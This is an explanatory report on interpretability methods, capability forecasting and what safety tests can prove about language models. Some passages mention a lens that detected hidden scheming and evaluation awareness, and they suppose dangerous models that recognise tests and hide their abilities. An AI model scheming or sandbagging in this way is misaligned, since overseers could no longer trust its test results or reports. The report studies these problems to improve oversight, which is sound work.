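Superposition therefore works only if features are sparse, meaning that few of them are present at once. Most real features are sparse. A feature for Texas, for example, is absent from most sentences. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes how the toy network built by Elhage et al. represented more features as the features became sparser. Neuron 1 in the example responds to all three features, which shows why it is misleading to interpret neurons one at a time.

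Larger networks have room for many more features. With 100 neurons, two random patterns typically overlap by only about 0.1, where 1 means identical, so thousands of features can share the neurons with little interference.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a separate, simpler network that researchers train to undo superposition. They run the language model on a large body of text and record its activations at one point, which form a list of numbers, x. The autoencoder converts x into a much longer list, z, and then tries to rebuild x from z:

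z = f(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂z + b₂

W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ are the autoencoder's own weights, and f turns negative values into zeros. Each column of W₂ is a pattern of activity, which is the autoencoder's guess at one feature, and the matching entry in z is how strongly that feature is present. Training looks for the weights that minimise:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|z|

The first part measures the error in rebuilding x. The second penalizes using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between the two parts. People or another language model then read the passages in which a feature is active and label it, for example as "legal terminology".

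This procedure is not guaranteed to find the features the network uses. In the two-neuron example, Texas and rhyme together produced (0.5, 0.87). The autoencoder could represent this with two features, each at strength 1, for a penalty of 2λ, or learn a single "Texas and rhyme" feature with that pattern, for a penalty of λ. Both rebuild the activity perfectly. If Texas and rhyme often occur together, training can favor the combined feature even though the network has no such feature.

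In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested four leading types of autoencoder on artificial data whose true features were known. The data had 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, every type captured about 71% of the variation in the data, but three found only 7–9% of the true features and the best found 43%.

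The autoencoders found the common features and missed the rare ones. This is a problem for assessing danger, because knowledge of how to make a particular toxin is likely to be active very rarely. Under easier conditions, where all the features were equally common, the best type of autoencoder found 99.9% of them.

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so researchers usually judge autoencoders by indirect scores. Korznikov and colleagues tested these scores by training autoencoders with one part fixed at random values or kept close to them. These partly random autoencoders did about as well as normal ones. They scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for normal ones, on how easily their features could be labelled, and 0.73, compared with 0.72, on whether changing a feature edited the model's behaviour as intended.

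This is good evidence that a high score does not prove an autoencoder has found real features, but weaker evidence that normal autoencoders learn nothing. In one of the partly random versions, each pattern only had to keep a similarity of 0.8 with its random starting point. Such a pattern can also have a similarity of 0.6 with a pattern completely unrelated to the start (0.8² + 0.6² = 1), so the autoencoder could still learn a good deal.

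### Tracing one answer

A list of features does not explain how the model gets from a question to an answer. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, introduced a way to draw the steps as an attribution graph, a diagram of which features affected which others on one prompt. A language model has layers of neurons, which process information about each fragment of text, and attention layers, which move information between fragments. The method works like this:

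1. Researchers train a relative of the sparse autoencoder, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the neuron layers. Each of its features reads the model's activity at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones.
2. They swap the transcoder in for the neurons. The result is a replacement model made of features that people can try to label.
3. For the prompt they want to study, they copy the attention patterns from the original model. They also add "error nodes", which supply whatever the transcoder got wrong.
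4. They calculate how much each active feature adds to each later one. This is the first feature's activation multiplied by the weight of the connection between them. If a "Dallas" feature has an activation of 2 and its connection to a "Texas" feature has a weight of 0.5, it adds 1 to the input of "Texas".
5. They remove the features and connections that matter least, group similar features by hand, and label the groups.
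6. They return to the original model, suppress or strengthen a group of features, and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

Without error nodes, the replacement is a rough copy. With the best transcoder for a small test model, the replacement's most likely next fragment matched the original's in about 50% of cases, on prompts that excluded the easiest ones. Adding error nodes makes the outputs match exactly, but only because these nodes make up the difference, and nobody can interpret them. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that removing the error nodes from a similar kind of feature diagram made the model's performance collapse. The performance therefore depended on the part that people can't interpret.

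Because the attention patterns are copied, the graph shows what information moved from one word to another but not why the model moved it. Simplifying the graph loses information too. Ameisen and colleagues usually cut the number of nodes to a tenth, which lost about 20% of the behaviour the graph explained and often still left hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections.

### What the graphs showed in Claude 3.5 Haiku

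*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, using a transcoder with 30 million features.

In one prompt, the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model could have memorised the answer, Austin, from a similar sentence. The graph showed such a shortcut, a direct link from "Dallas" to "Austin", but also a two-step route through "Texas". When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

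The researchers also studied how the model wrote rhymes. Given a line ending in "grab it", it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the second line began, and when the researchers suppressed those for "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit". They then inserted features for a chosen word into 25 random poems, and the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. But they found such planning features in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the model doesn't always plan or the transcoder missed some of the features.

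To add 36 and 59, the model estimated that the total was about 92, separately computed that the last digit was 5, and combined the two to get 95. When asked how it got the answer, it described carrying the 1, the standard method taught in school. A model's account of its own method is therefore poor evidence of how it computed an answer.

Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published were successes, and even those capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Each graph covers a single prompt and takes a trained person an hour or two to read, so reading the graphs for a thousand prompts would take about a working year.

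### Words the model is ready to produce

A newer method is much cheaper to use. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, built a tool called the Jacobian lens, which translates a model's activations into a ranked list of words. For each layer, they measured how a small change in activity there affects the last layer, for the current fragment and later ones, and averaged this over 1,000 prompts:

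J = average of (change in last layer / change in this layer)

J is a table of numbers. Multiplying a layer's activations by J and then applying the model's normal output step gives a score for every fragment in the model's vocabulary. High scores go to words the model is ready to produce in the right context, even if that context never comes up.

When the prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider", a word in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing the spider pattern with the ant pattern changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 questions with a hidden middle step, swaps like this produced the predicted answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

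The method can also miss information that a model uses. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, so it was using information about the language that the swap had not changed.

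The patterns that the lens can detect account for at most 10% of the variation in the model's activity. At each point in the text, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest of these patterns that the model was not about to put into words. Performance fell to almost nothing on questions that took several steps of reasoning, but hardly changed on multiple-choice questions. A model can therefore have abilities that rely almost entirely on activity the lens can't detect.

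The lens also found hidden scheming and signs of evaluation awareness in some tests, so it is useful for finding problems. But Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that monitoring with it would be enough. A harmful behaviour that training has made automatic might bypass the patterns the lens reads, and the lens works poorly for ideas that no single fragment names.

### Explaining a network that has learned nothing

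In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. An analysis that was standard at the time found parts of its brain that seemed to respond. The analysis had made very many comparisons without correcting for those that would look significant by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has a similar problem. Its example is a version of the language network BERT with random weights, which had learned nothing. A simple classifier trained on its activations could still tell positive film reviews from negative ones better than chance. This is possible because even a random network passes on some information about the words it receives, and the classifier can learn which words go with praise. The classifier's success shows that the information is present in the network, but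 doesn't show that the network uses it.

Researchers can guard against this mistake by running the same analysis on a randomised copy of the network and checking whether the trained one gives a clearly stronger result. Several incompatible explanations can also fit the same behaviour, which is harder to deal with. If a room has two lamps on, each bright enough to read by, someone who switches off one at a time will find that the room stays bright and may conclude that neither lamp matters. Networks often have similar backups, so disabling one component may change nothing even if it was contributing. A developer who disables the apparent source of a dangerous skill therefore can't assume that the network has no other way to produce it.

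Swapping experiments are less open to this criticism than labels alone. Replacing Texas with California changed the answer to the right city, which a made-up explanation would be unlikely to predict. But *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites studies in which even methods that intervene in a network produced explanations for random networks, so intervening doesn't guarantee a correct explanation either.

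### Worms, flies and a microprocessor

Biologists have spent decades trying to work out how animals behave from the wiring of their nervous systems. In 1986, they published a map of the nervous system of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. The map showed which neurons connect, but not how strong the connections are or, in many cases, whether one neuron excites or inhibits the next. An artificial network's weights give both the strength of each connection and whether it excites or inhibits.

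The connectome of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, followed in 2024. Shiu and colleagues (2024) used it to build a simulation in which every neuron followed the same simple rule, with predictions of which neurons excite others and which inhibit them. When they activated the simulated neurons that sense sugar, the simulation correctly predicted other neurons that respond to taste and that the fly needs to start feeding. It also identified a circuit for cleaning the antennae. The simulation left out hormone-like signals, direct electrical connections and the detailed shapes of neurons, and it had no body, so it could not show how hunger changes what a fly does.

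Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) modelled the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion. They took the connections between neurons from maps and set the neurons' unknown properties by training the model to detect movement in videos. The model's predictions agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies. But the researchers had to know what the circuit was for, and someone looking for an unknown ability in a language model doesn't have that information.

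Both simulations worked because the researchers combined the map with other knowledge and asked about a particular behaviour, but neither simulation lists everything a fly can do.

More data might not be enough to explain what a network can do. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested popular neuroscience methods on an early computer chip that engineers understand completely. They used a simulation of the chip, so they could record everything and run any experiment. In one, they removed transistors (tiny switches) one at a time and checked whether the chip could still start each of three video games. Removing some transistors stopped only one game. Those transistors did basic operations, such as addition, that the game happened to need, but a similar result in a brain might be mistaken for the discovery of a part devoted to that game. The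 methods found real patterns in the data but did not reveal how the chip works.

The chip's designers understand it through concepts such as registers and instructions, which the analyses did not recover. Complete records of a neural network are likewise of limited use without the right concepts, and researchers don't yet know whether features are the right ones.

### What internal evidence can support

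The best internal evidence can show that a particular process took place. For example, the swap from Texas to California is strong evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku used an intermediate step on that prompt. If researchers found features for deceiving the user, and strengthening them made the model deceive more, its developer would have good reason to act.

Failing to find a process is much weaker evidence. Lindsey and colleagues say that if their method found no problem, this would be only a "very modest update" against the idea that a model is dangerous. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, and that the method would reveal the problem in a quarter of dangerous models and never raise a false alarm. If it finds nothing, the chance falls only to 7.7%:

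(0.10 × 0.75) / (0.10 × 0.75 + 0.90) ≈ 0.077

Even a perfect graph would not show that a model lacks an ability, because it describes the model's activity on only one prompt. The model might show the ability with prompts or tools that nobody has tried. To prove that the ability is absent, researchers would need to show that no possible input produces it, and current methods can't account for all the model's activity on even one input.

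### The case for a theory of deep learning

Simon and colleagues expect a general theory to emerge that would predict important properties of a network from its design, data and training procedure. They call this theory learning mechanics. They compare today's neural networks with steam engines, which people built by trial and error before thermodynamics explained them.

They point to five kinds of progress:

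- Mathematicians can fully solve the training of some simplified networks.
- Networks become easier to analyse in the limit of infinite width or depth.
- Simple empirical laws, including scaling laws, describe some overall results of training.
- Researchers can separate the effects of some training settings, and carry good settings from small models over to large ones.
- Different networks often develop similar internal representations.

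Simon and colleagues also argue that deep learning is unusually easy to study. The rule that updates a network's weights is written in its code, whereas physicists had to infer the laws of motion from observation. Experiments are easy to repeat, and a wrong prediction shows up quickly. These advantages are a good reason to expect more progress than neuroscience has made with brains, where most of the relevant numbers are unknown.

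But the theory they describe might not answer the questions that matter most for safeguards. It is mainly meant to predict overall statistics and average cases, not to guarantee anything about the worst case. The theory of gases predicts the pressure in a tank without following any one molecule. Likewise, a theory of learning might predict a model's average error on text very accurately without showing whether the model can explain how to make a particular nerve agent. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that describing everything should not be the theory's goal.

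They expect learning mechanics to help with such details indirectly, by supporting mechanistic interpretability, and they compare learning mechanics to physics and interpretability to biology. A theory that explained when networks develop features, and what form those features take, would let researchers check whether an autoencoder had found the right ones.

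## Can capabilities be predicted before a model is tested?

Scaling laws, one kind of progress that Simon and colleagues point to, already let developers predict before training how well a model will predict text. Developers would much rather know which dangerous abilities it will have, because safeguards take time to build and the weights must be secure as soon as they exist. But nobody has found a reliable way to forecast a model's abilities from its predicted performance on text.

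### Prediction loss

Pretraining is the stage in which a language model learns to predict the next token (fragment) of a text. The model gives every possible token a probability, and its loss on each token is:

loss = −ln(probability the model gave to the token that came next)

Suppose a model gave probabilities of 90%, 50% and 10% to three successive tokens in a text. Its losses are 0.11, 0.69 and 2.30, and the average is 1.03. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average loss. Here it is 2.8, which means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens. Researchers measure the average loss, also called log-perplexity, on held-out text, which the model did not see in training.

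Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss falls in a regular way as developers add weights, data and computation. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and fitted this formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the uncertainty in the text itself, which no model can remove. The other two terms are the extra loss from having a limited model and limited data. With their estimates (E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28), the formula gives these losses for two of DeepMind's models:

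| Model | Weights | Training tokens | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited data | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.08 | 0.16 | 1.94 |

The two models took a similar amount of computation to train. Chinchilla was a quarter of the size but did better on most tests, as its lower loss would suggest. Besiroglu and colleagues later found in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) that the published constants fit the original data poorly, so the second decimal place is not very reliable.

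These forecasts can be very accurate. According to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth as much computation.

### Why a smooth loss can hide a sudden ability

Researchers don't fully agree on why loss falls so smoothly. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that a network learns many separate skills, each abruptly, starting with those that are useful most often. The loss is averaged over a huge number of tokens, so thousands of small jumps average out to a smooth curve.

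If this is right, developers can learn almost nothing about any one skill from the curve. Suppose one token in ten million depends on a certain piece of chemical knowledge, and learning it cuts the loss on those tokens from 5 to 1. The average loss falls by 0.0000004, which no developer would notice.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. The paper lists dozens of examples. In one, the smaller versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on a set of arithmetic problems, and scores jumped at 13 billion weights.

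Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring rule produced many of these jumps. Most of the reported cases used rules that gave no partial credit. If a task has ten steps, all of them must be right, and mistakes are independent, then steady improvement on each step looks like this:

| Accuracy on each step | Chance of getting all ten right |
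|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Raising the accuracy of each step from 80% to 95% raises success on the whole task from 11% to 60%. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many digits were wrong, the jump became a gradual improvement. They also produced jumps in image networks, where nobody had reported any, just by choosing a harsher scoring rule. Wei and colleagues had themselves mentioned all-or-nothing scoring as a possible cause.

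This explanation is convincing for arithmetic, but it doesn't make emergent abilities harmless or easy to forecast. People usually need the whole task done. A phone number with one wrong digit won't reach the right person, and a model whose success rate on a ten-step cyberattack rises from 11% to 60% has become much more dangerous, even if the underlying change was gradual. Testers can use the smooth quantity to forecast this only if they know what the steps are and measure them in earlier models.

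Later work also found jumps that partial credit does not remove. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared models of different sizes at the same loss and found that they did about equally well on tests. On some tests, including GSM8K, the models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a particular value, even under scoring rules that rewarded small improvements. So loss may be a better guide to abilities than size is, but researchers still have to find each threshold.

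On multiple-choice tests, a model's score also depends on the probabilities it gives the wrong answers, as *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) explains. A model that gives the right option a probability of 40% answers correctly if the other three have 20% each, but incorrectly if one of them has 45%. A forecaster therefore has to predict the probabilities of the wrong answers too, and these change much less regularly with scale than the probability of the right one.

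Some abilities are predictable. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's success on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of its computation. But the GPT-4 technical report also describes a task called hindsight neglect, in which a model must judge whether a bet was wise by its odds, not its outcome. Larger models had been getting worse at this task, and GPT-4 reversed the trend.

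Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, gave small models extra training on a task, which made the jump in performance appear in weaker models than before. In some cases, this let them extrapolate correctly to models trained with up to four times as much computation. Training computation has often grown by more than that between successive generations of frontier models.

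### Perplexity as a shared measure

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that companies should publish their models' log-perplexity and use it to set common limits on development. He thinks pretraining gives a model its latent abilities and later training draws them out. Benchmarks stop being useful within a few years, but OpenAI has been able to track log-perplexity since its earliest models.

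The November 2026 post gives these approximate values, measured on held-out code from OpenAI's codebase. The perplexities assume natural logarithms, which are standard.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Ability that OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Unnamed model | 0.76 | 2.1 | New results on open problems in mathematics |
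| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | Unknown, but "transformative" |

From GPT-3.5 to the unnamed model, the typical (geometric mean) probability assigned to the correct next token rose only from 37% to 47%. Nobody could have predicted from those percentages that the later model would solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve. Pachocki agrees that it was unclear in advance which abilities would appear at which values, and he does not know what to expect at 0.70.

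He proposes that developers agree not to cross a certain level until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour better, for example by finding a successor to monitoring a model's written reasoning. He set no first limit and no date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

One clear advantage of limiting perplexity instead of computation is that the limit would still restrain researchers who found a way to train an equally good model with a tenth of the computation.

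### Objections to the proposal

The most serious objection is that log-perplexity doesn't reflect what models gain from later training. thezvi points out that the log-perplexity values for OpenAI's models barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Over that period, OpenAI taught its models to reason at length, and their time horizons grew from minutes to hours. A perplexity limit would have reflected almost none of this progress. Pachocki lists the same weakness, so he wants limits to combine perplexity with other measurements.

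Scores also depend on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Suppose a model's losses on a passage add up to 250. The average loss per token is 1.00 if the tokenizer splits the passage into 250 tokens and 1.09 if it makes 230 longer ones, although the model predicts the passage equally well. thezvi mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer made longer tokens, this could have hidden some progress during the flat years. Dividing the total loss by the number of bytes in the text removes the problem.

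The choice of test text also matters. OpenAI's models may be unusually good at OpenAI's code, and Pachocki says that code is a poor test of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of what those models trained on. Microsoft provided a partial check when it tested its own MAI-2 Base, with OpenAI's permission, on the same data with the same tokenizer. The model scored 0.819, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. Most companies don't have access to OpenAI's test set, and they may not want to share their own.

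Another objection, which PYMNTS attributes to Google DeepMind researchers, is that a low score does not prove a model is accurate. This is true but matters less here, because a limit on development requires a sign of growing ability, not a guarantee of correct answers.

Progress is hard to interpret because the floor, E in the scaling formula, is unknown. If the floor for OpenAI's test set is 0.60, a drop in loss from 0.76 to 0.68 is half of the possible improvement. If the floor is 0.30, the same drop is about a sixth.

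### Did progress speed up in 2026?

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the log-perplexity values OpenAI published for 13 models. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is seven times as fast. A developer would take about five or six months to get from 0.76 to the window of 0.68–0.70 at the faster rate, and roughly three years at the slower rate.

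thezvi reports that Toby Ord suspects the shape of the graph is a measurement artefact. thezvi doubts this but considers it possible, and adds that OpenAI admits to having little held-out data. One possible cause is contamination, which would make loss fall faster on the test set than on other text. Microsoft's result makes this a less likely explanation for values around 0.82, since its model presumably did not train on OpenAI's codebase, but it can't rule it out for lower ones. A second test set from an unrelated source would be a better check.

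The acceleration could also be real but temporary. The forum post *gw's Shortform* (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then released the accumulated improvements at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the model from around March 2026 as the result of two years of research. Pachocki similarly attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computation, and only a smaller part to AI doing the research.

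The fall from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 averages about 0.04 a year over three and a half years, which is twice the earlier rate but little more than a quarter of the later one. Less than a year of data is too little to justify extending the later rate far into the future, particularly if much of the fall was catching up. But relying on a return to the slower rate would also be a mistake, because Pachocki says that AI has already made meaningful contributions to the design of the newest models.

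Log-perplexity, like the Epoch Capabilities Index, can therefore give early warning of new abilities, but it doesn't show whether they will be in poetry or hacking.

### Predicting success from profiles

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) rate each question on 18 scales rather than relying on a single number. The scales cover abilities such as quantitative reasoning, areas of knowledge such as natural science, and features such as how unusual the question is. A language model assigns the ratings using written descriptions of each level, starting at 0 for no demand.

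The researchers then look at how a model's success rate changes as the demand on each scale rises. Its ability on a scale is roughly the level at which it has an even chance of success. Suppose a question about a drug dose is at level 3 for quantitative reasoning and level 4 for scientific knowledge. A model with an ability of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning and 2.5 in scientific knowledge will probably get it wrong, and its profile shows that this is because it lacks the knowledge. To make precise predictions, the researchers train a separate program on the model's past successes and failures, using the 18 ratings as input.

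They tried this on 15 language models and about 16,000 questions from 20 benchmarks. The method was about 88% accurate at predicting whether models such as GPT-4o would answer a question correctly, and it did better than rival methods on unfamiliar kinds of task. The 88% figure is hard to judge without knowing how often the models were right, because if a model gets 80% of the questions right, always predicting success will be 80% accurate.

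The method could be useful for safeguards because experts could rate the demands of a dangerous task without asking a model to carry it out. But the evidence for it comes from short questions, and a long attack with tools may depend on skills that none of the scales cover. The method also needs results from the model whose performance it predicts, so it can predict how an existing model will do on new tasks but not what next year's model will be able to do.

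### The data behind dated forecasts

Forecasts of future models usually extend a trend in benchmark scores, often against computation or time. Costa (2026) tried to build such a forecast in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* and concluded that the public data could not support it without strong extra assumptions. He collected records on 62 AI systems up to 12 August 2026, but only seven had both an estimate of training computation and a METR time horizon. Companies had not disclosed training computation for any closed 2026 model in his sample, and none of the 35 open-weight models had a METR time horizon.

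Changing the tests can also change the measured rate of progress. METR measured seven systems on both the old and the new version of its suite, and Costa compared the results on a logarithmic scale. He found a slope of 1.206 (95% interval 1.021 to 1.390), whereas the slope would be 1 if the versions differed only by a constant factor. At that slope, a doubling on the old version corresponds to a 2.3-fold increase on the new one, so a doubling time of 4.8 months becomes 4.0 months for the same models. He estimates that researchers would need to test about 23 to 31 systems on both versions to detect a 10% distortion reliably.

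The sources are also concentrated, since METR's time horizon programme supplied 52 of the 71 quantitative results in the audit. Any error in how METR times its tasks could affect all 52, so they are not independent evidence of a trend.

Costa's paper is a single-author preprint, and he chose the systems himself, so the exact percentages describe his sample and not the whole field. His central complaint is still hard to dismiss, because the computation figures are missing for the most capable models. He wants forecasters to state which version of a test they are predicting and how they connected it to earlier versions, but he does not claim that forecasting is impossible.

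### How have forecasts turned out?

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) how likely an AI system was to reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) reports average answers of 8.6% for the experts and 2.3% for the superforecasters. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that level in July 2025.

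Forecasts like these are often judged by their Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't). A perfect forecast gets 0, and a forecast of 50% always gets 0.25. The experts' average gets (1 − 0.086)² ≈ 0.84 and the superforecasters' gets 0.95. One surprise doesn't prove bad judgment, since events with a probability of 8.6% should happen about one time in twelve. But both groups also underestimated progress on several benchmarks in the same tournament.

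Forecasters in a 2021 contest organised by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt underestimated progress in mathematics and overestimated progress in adversarial robustness, which is how often an image classifier is right when someone has altered the picture slightly to fool it. *AI Forecasting* (2022) reports that they expected the best score on MATH, a set of competition problems, to be 12.7% by June 2022, and it was 50.3%. For adversarial robustness, they expected about 70%, and the best result was about 67%. The overestimate was much smaller than the underestimate, but the combination is unfortunate for safeguards, because abilities grew faster than expected and resistance to attack grew more slowly.

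Developers have also expected too much of their own models. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* describes reports from late 2024 that large training runs at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had disappointed the companies. OpenAI's flat log-perplexity from those years is consistent with these reports. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5, Pachocki still called recent progress "surprisingly slow" and predicted much larger gains, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been "surprisingly slow"*.

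Within months, the errors were in the opposite direction. Zvi writes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, well below METR's central estimate of about 2 for Anthropic. Nobody scored this forecast formally, and the bottom of METR's range just meets the top of Greenblatt's. But Greenblatt follows the subject closely, and a developer that had planned its safeguards around his estimate would probably have had much less time than it expected.

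## When can a developer conclude that a model is not dangerous?

Because forecasts of a model's capabilities can be far off, developers still have to test each finished model and compare the results with capability thresholds, the levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards. In its 2025 framework, for example, OpenAI rates a model "High" in biology if it could give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical weapon.

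Nobody can directly test whether a model would help novices make a weapon such as anthrax, because no responsible company would ask them to try. Developers instead use substitutes, such as quizzes, questions about laboratory mistakes, and trials in which volunteers write plans with and without the model. Developers also revise the thresholds they judge models against. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists changes to its thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons, so a model that was below a threshold in one report might not be below it in the next.

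### The inability argument

A developer making the inability argument claims that a model is safe to release because tests show it can't do the dangerous thing. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* says companies relied on this argument for about two years. Lawrence Chan of METR explains the reasoning: a model that does badly on a biology quiz is unlikely to help anyone make a bioweapon.

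A low score on even a crude biology quiz is good evidence that a model can't help much with making a biological weapon, because helping requires knowing some biology. But a high score reveals very little about whether the model is dangerous, because making a weapon also takes materials, practical skill and much else that the quiz leaves out.

Models soon began to do well on the tests that were easy to run. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that both OpenAI and Anthropic used in judging biological risk, came out in 2023, and models reached human level within a year. Lab-Bench, a test of biology research skills, appeared in July 2024. By September, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% on its questions about fixing errors in laboratory instructions, compared with about 79% for human experts. In early 2025, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems, predicted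 that inability arguments would fail within a year.

The same thing happened with tests of AI research. The forum user wunan relays a complaint that all of these tests in one Anthropic system card (the report a developer publishes with a model) were close to saturation, so they gave very little evidence against a dramatic speed-up in research.

Harder tests can make the argument work again for a while, but they cost more and take longer. The argument also still works for abilities far beyond current models. In November 2026, for example, Anthropic judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, was not close to being able to replace all of the company's research staff.

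### What a clean result proves

Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 models are dangerous, and that a safety test raises an alarm for 80% of the dangerous models and 10% of the harmless ones. A model gets a clean result if the test raises no alarm.

| | Dangerous models | Harmless models |
|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 100 | 900 |
| Clean result, if the test catches 80% | 20 | 810 |
| Clean result, if the test catches 40% | 60 | 810 |

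With the better test, 20 of the 830 models with clean results are dangerous, or 2.4%. With the worse one, it is 60 out of 870, or 6.9%. The general formula is:

P(dangerous, given a clean result) = d(1 − c) / [d(1 − c) + (1 − d)(1 − f)]

Here d is the chance, before the test, that a model is dangerous, c is the share of dangerous models that the test flags, and f is the share of safe models that it wrongly flags.

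Developers rarely know what share of dangerous models their test catches. A test that catches 80% under good conditions would catch only 40% if half of the dangerous models recognised the test and hid their ability. If all of them did, it would catch none, and a model that passed would have an 11% chance of being dangerous. That is slightly higher than before the test, because false alarms would have removed 90 harmless models from the group while every dangerous model remained.

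The answer also depends on d. If half of all models are dangerous before testing, a clean result on the better test leaves an 18% chance that the model is dangerous, instead of 2.4%. This is another reason the inability argument weakens as models improve. Even if the test stays equally good at catching dangerous models, a clean result is less reassuring when more models are dangerous.

A second test that also catches 80% would reduce the 2.4% to about 0.5% if its mistakes were independent of the first test's. If both tests fail for the same reason, such as a poor harness, the second may add almost nothing.

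*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) recommends estimating c by trying the test on a reference model known to have the dangerous ability. Companies often build such models, but according to Kaur they almost never publish how often their tests detect the ability. The estimate will be too high if the new model hides its ability and the reference model doesn't.

### How large a safety test has to be

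Many safety tests measure how often a model gives harmful answers, not whether it is able to. Kaur calculates how many prompts such a test needs. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model answers harmfully once in 1,000 prompts or, as the tester would consider acceptable, once in 2,000. AdvBench, a popular set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. A model with the higher rate is 77% as likely to get through all of them without a harmful answer as a model with the lower rate:

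(0.999 / 0.9995)⁵²⁰ ≈ 0.77

A tester who first thought the two rates equally likely would still give the higher one a 44% chance after a clean result. If the rates are instead one in 100 and one in 200, the ratio is only 0.07, and a clean result lowers the chance of the higher rate from 50% to 7%. So the same benchmark can provide strong evidence about common harms and almost none about rare ones.

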